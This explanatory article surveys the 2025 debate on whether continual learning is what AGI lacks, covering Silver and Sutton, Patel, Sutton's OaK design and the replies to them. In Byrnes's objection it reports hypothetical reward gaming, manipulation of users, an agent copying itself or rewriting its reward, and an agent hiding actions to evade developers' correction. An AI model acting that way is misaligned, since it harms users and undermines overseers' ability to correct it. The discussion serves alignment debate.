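# The 2025 Debate over Continual Learning as the Missing Ingredient for AGI

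## What continual learning means, and how language models learned in early 2025

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep learning from new experience after its release, retaining both what it learns and what it knew before. People learn this way all their lives, but the large language models of early 2025, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly did not. A company trained a model and released it, and the model then stayed the same until the company trained another. Several prominent researchers and commentators argued that year that this gap puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) years or a decade away. Unless qualified, AGI means AI that can do nearly all the knowledge work people do. According to the abstract of a 2025 conference keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, researchers "often point to continual learning as a major missing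 component". Others replied that longer inputs, saved notes, more training or automated research would make up for the lack.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network with billions of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in tiny steps until the network's output is useful.

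The first stage is pretraining. The network receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on roughly 15 trillion tokens. A pretrained model continues text even when the user wants an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, with only pretraining, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, built on the same pretrained network, gave only the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

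The difference comes from fine-tuning, which is further training after pretraining. Developers first fine-tune the model on sample instructions and answers, still one token at a time. They then ask people which of two whole responses is better, and train the model to produce the kind people prefer.

A newer stage uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on problems whose answers a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and applied the method to mathematics and to checkable instructions. The model makes many attempts at one problem. Each complete attempt, from start to final reward, is called an episode. A verification function checks each result, replacing the second neural network that earlier methods used to predict human approval. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make the tokens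 in successful attempts more likely. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a typical case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), in which three of 100 attempts reach the right answer and every token in those three becomes more likely.

All of this happens before release, after which the model's weights stay fixed. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, as *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, explains. There are decent reasons to keep the weights fixed. A model that learned from every user's feedback would also learn from malicious feedback, and many methods for testing and aligning models assume that the model doesn't change.

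### Weights and the context window

A model in use therefore draws on two stores of information: its weights, which are normally the same for every user, and its context window. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any files the user has added. Several companies offer models with windows of roughly one to two million tokens. According to Transformer, two million tokens is about 25 novels.

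Karpathy called what the weights hold a "hazy recollection" of the training text, like something a person read a year ago, and compared the context window to working memory. A model asked about a book gives a roughly right answer, and a much better one if the chapter is pasted into the window. Patel quantified the difference in the same conversation. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token of its training text, but it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in the context window, some 35 million times as much. That ratio overstates the difference in knowledge because it measures storage. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so no token can carry more than 17 bits by itself, which lowers the ratio to a few hundred at most. Karpathy's point still holds, because the weights keep only a heavily compressed version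 of their training text, while the window keeps its text in full.

Models can also learn a new pattern from the context window alone, which researchers call in-context learning. In an experiment Karpathy recalled, a network received the coordinates of several points on a straight line, then the first coordinate of a new point, and produced the second without any change to its weights. Nobody is sure how this works inside large models. Karpathy thought the network's layers might internally run something like a small version of the training procedure, but added "who knows."

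### One correction, from typing to loss

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) gives a small example of both stores in use. Patel was writing an essay with a language model, passage by passage. Four paragraphs in, all the model's suggestions had been bad, so Patel rewrote a whole paragraph and gave it to the model as a replacement, with a rude remark.

The new paragraph then becomes a sequence of tokens in the context window, but the model's weights do not change. The model computes each token of the next paragraph from those weights and everything in the window, which now includes a sample of the style Patel likes, and its suggestions improve. When the session ends, the window is cleared. The next session starts, as Karpathy put it, with "zero tokens in the window", and Patel is working with the same model that produced the bad paragraphs.

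Parts of the correction can survive in other ways. Some chat products save notes about a user in a separate database and paste them into later windows. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compresses a long session into a summary so that work can continue. Engineers call this kind of software around a model "scaffolding". A note like "prefers short sentences" would carry over to the next session, but anything else the rewritten paragraph showed, such as lessons about rhythm or when to leave out a joke, would carry over only if a person or program had put it into words.

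### Three abilities under one name

With continual learning, the correction would last, but people who use the term want different things to last. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compares eight methods on the same model, concludes that continual learning is "not a single capability". People in the 2025 debate often conflated three abilities.

Continual learning in its most modest sense means remembering facts across sessions, such as the user's name, a deadline, or the decision to drop a chapter. A database and a search function can do much of this.

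Academic researchers, by contrast, have mostly used the term to mean changing a model's weights without harming its old skills. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulation, in which tasks arrive in sequence and the learner trains on each one with little or no data from earlier tasks. The aim is to keep the total error low across every task so far.

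Patel wanted an AI that improves at a job from little feedback, as a person does. The June essay's test is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands the channel, its audience and Patel's preferences as well as a human editor would. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a comparable standard for evaluators. A gain from experience must last through delay and interference, remain open to revision when the world changes, and carry over to cases beyond those remembered, none of which is established by a better score on one later task.

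Each ability can exist without the others. A chatbot can store every fact about Patel's channel and still be no better at editing its videos after six months. A developer can train a model on last year's news without harming its older skills, and the model may still learn nothing from an editor's remark. Improvement on the job also doesn't have to involve changing the weights. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) count adaptation "by any means" as learning, whether it happens through the weights or in context. Transformer's explainer takes the narrower view that learning is, at its core, the updating of weights. *Position* (2026) argues for combining weight updates and in-context adaptation in one system with separate memory modules. Much of the later disagreement depends on which ability people mean, since someone thinking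 of saved facts will consider the problem nearly solved, while someone thinking of the video editor will not.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting complicates the seemingly obvious remedy of writing Patel's correction into the weights. When a neural network is trained on task A and then on task B, its score on A often collapses. Researchers have known about this problem since the early days of neural networks.

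Two weights are enough to produce the effect. Let a network's output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at 0.

- Task A: for the input (1, 0) the output should be 1. Training raises w₁ to 1, and the network gets A exactly right.
- Task B: for the input (1, 1) the output should be 0. It is now 1, so training lowers both weights equally, to 0.5 and −0.5. The network gets B exactly right.
- Task A again: the output is 0.5, half of what it should be.

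Training on B never measured the error on A, so nothing stopped w₁ from changing. Yet weights of 1 and −1 would solve both tasks. If training alternates between the two examples, the weights approach these values. w₁ takes the values 1, 0.5, 1, 0.75, 1, 0.875 and so on, and the remaining error halves each round. Mixing in old data, which researchers call replay, helps because each step that increases the error on A is followed by one that corrects it, so the weights settle only at values that solve both tasks.

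*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* ran the full-sized version on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model got 500 examples each of tool use, financial questions and biology, in that order, with tests on all three throughout. The paper measures forgetting by taking a task's score at the end, subtracting its score just after the model trained on it, and averaging the results over the earlier tasks. A negative number means forgetting. One of the worst cases was GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. It raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40 percent, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Only one of the eight methods finished with every score at or above its starting level. It trains the weights while pulling the model back towards its own earlier outputs.

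How badly large models suffer is less clear. The survey by Hou and colleagues cites work in which successive rounds of fine-tuning eroded reasoning and reading comprehension, more so in larger models between one and seven billion weights. It also cites evidence that part of such losses is recoverable, because the knowledge is still in the network. And in experiments on models of up to 10 billion weights, a small share of old text in the mix kept the damage close to negligible. Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, adds an argument from practice: developers put a model through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in turn, and the whole pipeline would fail if each stage wiped out the last. (Lampinen sees the weaker spot in getting old learning to speed up new learning.)

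So Transformer goes too far when it says that developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned to update it. Replay still requires the old data, a training run, and someone to decide what goes into that run. This is ordinary work for a company preparing its next model, but it is a lot of work to update a model with one paragraph that one user rewrote.

### What the speakers meant by AGI, and by a date

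Whether AGI needs continual learning depends partly on the definition of AGI. Karpathy still uses the one he remembers from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at human performance or better. People now usually leave out physical work. He considers this a major concession, since he guesses that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is knowledge work that someone could do from home. Patel accepts the concession and looks at whether AI can hold down a whole job.

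Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that "a human being is not an AGI", since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. In the same interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever – We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he described the goal as a mind that can learn to do every job, and likened it to a brilliant 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet. He called this superintelligence, while Silver and Sutton write of "superhuman" agents. A model with fixed weights could in principle meet Karpathy's definition if its makers had trained it on enough jobs beforehand, but it could meet Sutskever's only if it could learn through notes and context.

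A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. In June 2025, Patel offered two such forecasts as 50/50 bets. He chose 2028 for AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people to chase missing invoices, and 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. Arrival in 2029 or 2045 would still be consistent with the second forecast. Patel called these distributions "super wide" and thought superintelligence in 2028 was plausible, so one early arrival would be only weak evidence against the forecast. Karpathy's "decade" is a looser estimate, a rough average of his intuitions from about 15 years in the field.

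### Who spoke when in 2025

- April: David Silver and Richard Sutton, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*
- 2 June: Dwarkesh Patel, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*
- August: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, in public remarks, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in a reply to Patel
- 26 September: Richard Sutton, in an interview with Patel
- 17 October: Andrej Karpathy, in an interview with Patel
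- 25 November: Ilya Sutskever, in an interview with Patel
- December: Patel again, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*

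## April 2025: Silver and Sutton propose that AI should learn from experience

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Richard Sutton, once Silver's teacher, shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. In April 2025 they released *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter for an MIT Press book. In it they argue for agents (programs that take actions towards a goal) that keep learning for as long as they run. They report no new experiments. They thought that existing technology was already a strong enough foundation, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", and that the shift to such agents was imminent.

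### Why they think human data is running out

Silver and Sutton grant that imitating human text produces competence at a huge range of tasks, but they doubt that it can go much beyond human ability, because the text doesn't contain, for example, proofs that nobody has found yet. They also say that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the sources good enough to improve a strong model, and that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing". They give no measurements of the slowdown. Their claim covers only progress from imitation, so a model that improved through reinforcement learning would support it.

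Silver and Sutton argue that synthetic data doesn't solve the problem if a fixed procedure generates it, because a strong learner soon outgrows the procedure. They want data that improves as the learner does, which an agent can produce by acting and observing what happens.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that software can check step by step. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated another 100 million by interacting with the proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

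Mathematics is well suited to learning from experience, though. A proof checker checks proofs reliably and at computer speed, while an agent that advises someone on sleep gets only one new night of data per night. It could collect 100 million nights from a million users in 100 days, but most of that would be evidence about people in general and very little about any one user. AlphaProof shows that experience can outgrow human data where a machine can easily check the result, but most office work has no such checker.

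### The four features

Reinforcement learning programs had beaten people at games long before chatbots, but in simulators with one precisely defined reward. Language models could handle a much wider range of tasks, but Silver and Sutton believe that the field then lost the ability of programs like AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, to discover strategies that no person had taught them, as they had in chess and Go. They intend the essay's four features to combine that kind of discovery with the breadth of language models.

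Silver and Sutton propose that an agent should learn from one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations. It could then keep adapting over months or years and pursue goals that take that long. An AI language tutor might accept a bad week if harder exercises improved the student's exam result, whereas a system that learns only from the quality of each answer would not learn to do so. The long stream is the feature of the proposal closest to continual learning.

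Silver and Sutton argue that agents should also act and observe in the world, beyond exchanging text with a user. These agents could run code, operate a computer through the same screen a person uses, read environmental sensors or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Prototypes of agents that operate computers already existed.

Silver and Sutton argue that rewards should come from the consequences of an agent's actions. Developers usually train a language model on somebody's opinion of its answer, given before anyone has acted on it, as when an expert reads a cake recipe and judges that it looks right. Silver and Sutton call a reward "grounded" if it measures what happened. People can provide grounded rewards too, for example by eating the cake and reporting whether it was any good. They object to relying on expert opinion because training will then discourage any better strategy that the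 rater doesn't recognise, which limits how good the agent can become.

Finally, Silver and Sutton suggest that the agent plan with a world model, a component that predicts the results of each possible action. The reasoning models of the time mostly wrote out their thoughts in human language, in imitation of human reasoning, and so could inherit human mistakes. A model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event through spirits, and correcting it would have required experiments rather than more text from the same period. With a world model, a health agent deciding whether to recommend a gym or a podcast would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, pick one, and correct the world model if the prediction was wrong.

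### How a user's wishes would set the reward

An agent that maximises one fixed measurement, such as steps walked, is of little use to somebody who wants help with something else. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward that depends on the user. For a user who wants to get fitter, it would work like this:

1. The user gives the agent a broad goal, "improve my fitness".
2. A separate neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world, and turns them into a single number, the reward. For this goal it might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken.
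3. The agent tries things, and reinforcement learning makes the actions that raise the number more likely.
4. Now and then the user reports how satisfied they are.
5. A second training process uses those reports to adjust the reward network, which may change the weight on each measurement or bring in others. The agent then goes on learning from the new reward.

This approach is called bi-level optimisation. The upper level optimises the user's satisfaction, using a small amount of human feedback, and the lower level optimises the measurements, which arrive continuously without human effort.

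In a made-up example of how the levels interact, a day's reward is steps/10,000 plus hours of sleep/8. A day with 10,000 steps and six hours of sleep scores 1.75, while one with 5,000 steps and eight hours scores 1.5, so the agent learns to recommend late walks. When the user complains of being tired, the upper level triples the weight on sleep in every later day's reward. The same two days would now score 3.25 and 3.5, so the agent learns to recommend going to bed earlier.

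### Byrnes's objection

Within weeks, Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, published a reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but argues that no one yet knows how to make such an AI's goals match those of its users.

Byrnes points out that if the fitness agent is rewarded for steps recorded by a wearable tracker, it can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. In the toy version above, a shaken tracker that registers 100,000 steps earns 10 points, more than any ordinary day under either weighting. If complaints then push the weight on steps to zero, the agent can still raise the sleep score by drugging the user. A Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. Researchers call this specification gaming, and it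 already happens on a small scale. One program playing a boat-racing game collected points by driving its boat in circles while the boat was on fire.

Byrnes therefore thinks the upper level doesn't help much. It selects among ways of combining measurements, and he thinks every available combination rewards something dangerous, so he calls the choice a "100-dimensional snake pit". The user's satisfaction is also a measurement, and an agent could raise it by pressuring or manipulating the user.

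A good reward wouldn't be enough either. This type of agent chooses plans using a learned estimate of future reward, and the estimate can be wrong about plans unlike any the agent has tried. The actual reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward.

Byrnes accepts that developers can now switch off a misbehaving agent, fix the reward and start again. He expects this to keep working for a while, with better products and bigger profits along the way, but only until an agent plans well enough to see the developers' intervention as an obstacle and hide what it is doing to avoid it. Chatbots are a poor guide to how such an agent would behave, because they get much of their friendliness from imitating people, and an agent that learns mainly from reward lacks that source. In *Foom & Doom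 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that open-ended continual learning brings severe alignment problems of its own.

In a section on risks, Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which stop thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also list three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when the world changes and notice that its behaviour is upsetting people. Its reward can be corrected step by step, so an agent told to make paperclips would get a different reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Finally, real-world experiments take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

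The second of these benefits does address specification gaming, and it is a good answer for mistakes that people notice early. It doesn't cover an agent that expects the correction and works to prevent it, which is the case Byrnes cares about and the essay doesn't discuss. Slow experiments offer some protection in drug development but very little in mathematics or programming, as AlphaProof's 100 million proofs suggest. Byrnes hasn't shown that every possible reward fails. He challenges the reader to write one down so that he can find the flaw, and he thinks a solution probably exists. He argues that nobody had one in April 2025. Silver came close to agreeing in a podcast excerpt that Byrnes quotes, where he suggested that an agent could respond to people's "distress signals" but did not claim to have the answers.

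### Sutton's OaK design and Oak Lab

Sutton had been working towards such an agent for years. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) set out a programme for the next five to ten years, with continual learning in deep networks as an early step. In August 2025 Sutton presented OaK, a fuller design in which every part of the agent keeps learning. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes it as a way to get AI "back on track to true intelligence".

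Each weight in OaK also has its own step size, which sets how far one training step can move it, and the agent learns these step sizes too. In the two-weight example of catastrophic forgetting, training on task B ruined performance on task A because it moved both weights equally. If the first weight's step size is one hundredth of the second's, the same training leaves the weights at about 0.99 and −0.99. The network then gets B right and is only 1% off on A. The hard part is learning which weights to protect without being told.

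The rest of the design concerns planning. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a later talk, lists five steps by which the agent builds its own abstractions. A robot in an office building, for example, might construct a feature such as being at the lift and make getting there a subtask. It would then learn a way to get there from anywhere on the floor (an "option"), learn a model of where the option leads, and plan whole trips using "go to the lift" as a single move. Sutton said in Sequoia's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the field had no system that learned a model and then planned with it. That goes too far, since MuZero, which Silver helped to build, did so in games in 2019. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, narrowed the claim to abstractions that the system finds by itself.

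In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. They want to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. They have published one early result, in the lab's first research post, which The Next Web describes in *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Standard training attributes each error to all the weights, so the network learns noise along with the pattern. The lab's algorithm, NetworkIDBD, is a neural-network version of an older algorithm of Sutton's and attributes errors more selectively. In the lab's tests, it learned the real pattern where the standard method failed. This is evidence for one component of OaK, but nobody has yet shown a complete OaK agent that learns a job.

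The founders admit they are far from their goal. Javed told Sequoia that running on 20 watts is impossible with current technology, because holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more, and estimated that it was five to ten years away. Sutton reasoned that computers double in efficiency every 18 months, or a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then. Five years at that rate would give only a tenfold improvement. Javed also expects results to get worse before they get better, and doesn't think the new algorithms will work on an existing language model, which would have to be trained from scratch. Sutton still hopes that combining learned step sizes with continual backpropagation, which keeps adding new random units to a network, will make continual learning far better within a couple of years.

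All this seems at odds with the essay's confidence in existing technology. When Sutton launched the lab, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". According to The Next Web, he also said they need "fundamentally new ideas".

### Silver's company

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), it raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power. By September it had hired six senior people it calls cofounders, four of whom had worked with Silver at DeepMind. None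 of these announcements included a technical result.

The company's plan is more radical than the essay. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, Huang and Lin promise a "superlearner" with "No pre-training. No imitation." Even AlphaProof began with 100,000 human proofs. The superlearner is to learn "in a world built to teach it", which sounds closer to the simulators of Silver's earlier work than to the essay's agents with real users and laboratories. Javed, Sutton's new partner, told Sequoia that a simulator made by engineers improves only when the engineers notice something wrong with it, and that agents should make the simulators they learn from. His objection would apply to the superlearner's world if people have to build it.

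## June 2025: Patel argues that models do not improve on the job

Silver and Sutton argued from the history of reinforcement learning, whereas Patel's essay of 2 June 2025 starts from a problem in his own work. He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce his podcast, and the experience made him expect AGI later than he had before.

Patel had the models turn automatic transcripts into readable text, find passages worth posting as clips, and write essays with him. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as both input and output, which should suit a language model better than almost any other office work. He rated the models five out of ten. He thought that was impressive, but he still hired people because his editors kept improving, unlike the models.

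### The argument in steps

Patel was answering people who say that the models of 2025 would change the economy more than the internet did, even if all progress in AI stopped. He didn't accept that big companies were slow to use them because their managers were stodgy. He thought the models lacked something. The essay is informal, but its reasoning comes to this:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
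2. Language models don't do this from one session to the next, so users are stuck with the abilities a model had on release.
3. Better instructions, further training and summaries of past sessions don't make up for the lack.
4. There is no obvious way to build continual learning into current models, so it probably won't arrive within a few years.
5. Until it does, AI will take over many tasks but far fewer whole jobs.

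The first premise matters most and has the least support, since Patel's evidence for it is his own staff. An editor who has spent two years on one show knows things about its audience that a newcomer can't, but someone who checks expense claims against a fixed policy may have little left to learn after a month. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made roughly this objection in his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), arguing that most hours of white-collar work are not bespoke in the way Patel's are. He also quoted Matt Reardon's complaint that Patel had overrated the difficulty of the work he knew best, though Mowshowitz thought Patel's job probably was harder to automate than most.

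Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied on Twitter and in the comments on Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He made the smaller point that people often count learning speed as part of intelligence, so Patel's contrast between the two depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Patel's premise still looks right for jobs like a podcast editor's, but his argument requires it to hold for most white-collar jobs, and he doesn't show that it does.

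### The saxophone

Patel supports the third premise by comparing it to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed instructions on what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student learns to play, however good the instructions become. Patel thinks anyone who tries to improve a model by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives at the start of every session, is in the same position as this teacher.

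Patel also considered fine-tuning models with reinforcement learning, but somebody would have to build a practice environment for each part of the job. His human editors didn't need one, because they noticed small things for themselves and thought about what he and the audience liked. A smarter model might create its own practice by turning one general remark into a batch of checkable exercises to train on. Patel wrote that this "just sounds really hard", and he didn't know how well it would carry over to different kinds of work.

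Patel expected summaries of past sessions to lose too much. Claude Code's summaries have an advantage because programming is already mostly text. Even so, after summarising a session, the model would often undo an optimisation that it and Patel had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

The saxophone analogy makes the problem look harder than it is for Patel's own tasks. Playing an instrument is a physical skill that nobody can fully put into words, but Patel's transcripts are already text, so he can paste a good paragraph into the next session instead of describing it. Mowshowitz doubted the analogy because a model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, look up far more, and write its own tools, and because the teacher can send in the same student, in exactly the same mental state, as many times as necessary.

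Patel makes a stronger version of the comparison in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), where the students write notes for one another, much as agents now write notes for their own later sessions. He maintains that even an infinite line of students could not write notes that would let a beginner play well on the first try. Whether text can hold enough had become a separate dispute in August 2025, when others argued that long context and saved notes would suffice.

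### Automation without further progress

The essay specifically disputes a claim that Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both researchers at Anthropic, made to Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 podcast episode. Bricken said that people should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled completely, because the tasks were so valuable and data on them so easy to collect. He said this would hold "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed that current algorithms were sufficient, given enough of the right data, and that the cost was trivial compared with white-collar salaries. He imagined pretraining a model on recordings of "every screen in America" and then using reinforcement learning on long tasks whose results are easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up and people like it.

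Patel estimated that if AI progress stalled completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He thought more data would change little without continual learning. He didn't explain how he arrived at the figure, and it isn't directly comparable with Bricken's claim, which was about tasks rather than jobs. A company could automate 60% of an editor's tasks and still need an editor. Patel agreed that many tasks would be automated. He disagreed more clearly with another of Douglas's forecasts, which didn't assume a stall. Douglas expected a "drop-in white collar worker" within five years, and very likely within two.

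Much depends on whether developers can record a job in advance. Recordings of a thousand video editors might teach a model to edit video, but they wouldn't include a preference that Patel formed later. The model would have to learn that after release, from its context or through more training. In the interview, Bricken responded by asking whether Patel was giving the models enough context. Douglas suspected that with a "Dwarkesh Podcast RL feedback loop" the models would become incredible at whatever Patel wanted, but said that users had no way to set one up.

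Douglas also explained why such a loop is hard to build. When Claude writes code for him, he sometimes closes a suggestion that is 90% right and copies out the part he wants. A system that counted this as a rejection would train the model away from nearly correct work. He said thumbs-up ratings can also be a terrible reward, citing OpenAI's trouble with a sycophantic model. He acknowledged that there was no evidence that models could learn as fast as people, and he thought it was an open question whether notes in text would be enough or developers would have to update the weights for each user. He still expected learning on the job to start appearing within a year or two. According to Transformer, he later predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

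### The two bets

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could handle all of his small business's taxes, and do it as well as a good general manager who had a week for the job. The task includes chasing invoices, tracking down receipts on different websites and sending the form to the tax authority. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI would match people at learning any white-collar job, picking it up as "easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly" as they do. An AI that learned a job thoroughly but needed ten times as much feedback as a person would not qualify, because all four adverbs have to hold. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on earlier dates for both predictions, although he wanted the terms of the second spelled out.

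Patel had three reasons for caution about how soon an agent could do taxes. An agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which makes each training attempt expensive. No collection of recorded computer use was comparable to the text on the internet. And even simple ideas take a long time to get working. The training method for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, seems simple in retrospect, but o1 came two years after GPT-4. Patel compared computer use in 2025 to language in the time of GPT-2, and the tax job to GPT-4, which came four years later. That comparison alone would put the tax job in 2029. He thought extra computing power and more researchers might make up for the shortage of data.

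Mowshowitz replied that taxes break down into small, common steps, most of which an AI or a person can check along the way. He thought that most of the two years behind o1 went into having the idea and committing to it, and that the implementation took about four months.

Patel's account of his opponents is a little unfair. He wrote that Douglas and Bricken expected an AI to handle the whole tax job by the end of 2026. In the interview with Patel, Douglas didn't think that an AI would do taxes "with a high degree of trust" by May 2026. He said it would by the end of that year if someone at one of the AI companies cared enough to train it, which he had earlier guessed would take one person-month of effort. He was sure only about things like company expense reports. But his condition helps Patel's case, because a new office manager can learn to do the taxes without an AI company deciding to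 work on them.

Patel had less basis for predicting when models would learn on the job. He saw no obvious way to get there, but GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, and a lot had happened since. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, whose comment Mowshowitz quotes, made a similar point about the difficulty of predicting when a breakthrough will come. Buterin thought this was the kind of limitation that lasts until somebody discovers "a magic trick".

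### Why he expected a jump

Patel's forecast of 2032 is consistent with his low opinion of the models of 2025. He was pessimistic about the next few years and very optimistic about the decades after them for the same reason. If the lack of continual learning keeps models out of most jobs, solving it should suddenly raise their value.

Copies of a model could perhaps also merge what they learned, which people can't do. A thousand copies working for six months would gather 500 years of experience across all the jobs they were doing. Patel thought that an AI that merged its copies' learning might in effect become a superintelligence without further improvement in its algorithms. Douglas had gone further in the interview, saying that the effect would be dramatic even if models learned a thousand times less efficiently than people.

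This argument depends on models learning on the job, on each lesson taking little computing power, and on copies being able to pool their lessons. Greenblatt noted that the jump would be slower if each lesson took a lot of computing power. In 2026 Patel conceded that merging many users' updates into one model may be harder than updating a separate copy for one user, although he expected a solution eventually.

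He expected a broken early version of it to come first and give people plenty of warning, because companies have reason to release new methods quickly. He also thought the chance of AGI arriving in any given year was highest before 2030. The computing power used for the largest training runs had been growing more than fourfold a year, and shortages of chips, electricity and money would end that growth around the end of the decade. If AGI hadn't arrived by then, that chance would fall, and the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

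### Greenblatt's reply: a difference of degree

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought he had only one serious disagreement with Patel. In the comments on Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave even odds of flexible online learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. This disagreement concerns the pace of future research and does not affect Patel's description of current models.

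Greenblatt accepted much of the conclusion. His own median for "things going crazy" was also around 2032, and he too doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. He objected to the claim that reinforcement learning can't resemble the way people learn. His guess was that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, because a colleague tells them or because they look at the result, and then adjust. A model could do the same. It would do it worse at present, for two reasons:

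- **Self-verification.** Models are worse at judging whether their own work is good, especially once training rewards them for satisfying that judgement.
- **Sample efficiency.** Models learn less from each piece of feedback.

Greenblatt called both differences quantitative and said that AI was improving at both. But a quantitative difference can still rule a model out for a job. Suppose an editor needs five comments to learn what makes a good clip and a model needs 5,000. If Patel comments on one clip a week, the model will take about 96 years to learn. A model with good enough self-verification to judge clips as Patel does could practise on 5,000 of them overnight. But a model that had only noticed that good clips tend to open with a bold claim would learn from this practice to pick ever bolder openings. Feedback is scarce in most jobs, so a model's ability to judge its own work probably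 matters more than how much it learns from each comment.

Later experiments suggest that this ability is still unreliable. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) studies agents with fixed weights that write themselves rules based on records of past attempts. An agent may act on a mistaken rule and later infer the same mistake from the records of those actions. The paper's remedy, however, raised overall success on new tasks in tests with three models.

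Researchers have also made progress on learning from single mistakes. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes agents that turn feedback about a mistake into a LoRA, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. The agent uses the LoRA to retry the task immediately and keeps it for later. Over three encounters with a task, this nearly doubled the rate of recovery from mistakes compared with simply trying again. The tests covered jobs such as terminal coding and web search, where success is easier to recognise than in choosing a clip. Still, the results weaken Patel's fourth premise, because they show at least one way for the kind of model he was using to retain lessons.

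### Do other failings come first?

Greenblatt also doubted that a lack of learning was the main thing holding models back in June 2025. AI agents couldn't match a programmer given three hours for a task, and he thought this was typically because they were bad agents or got confused. He allowed that a lack of learning might well be what limited models' usefulness for Patel's podcast.

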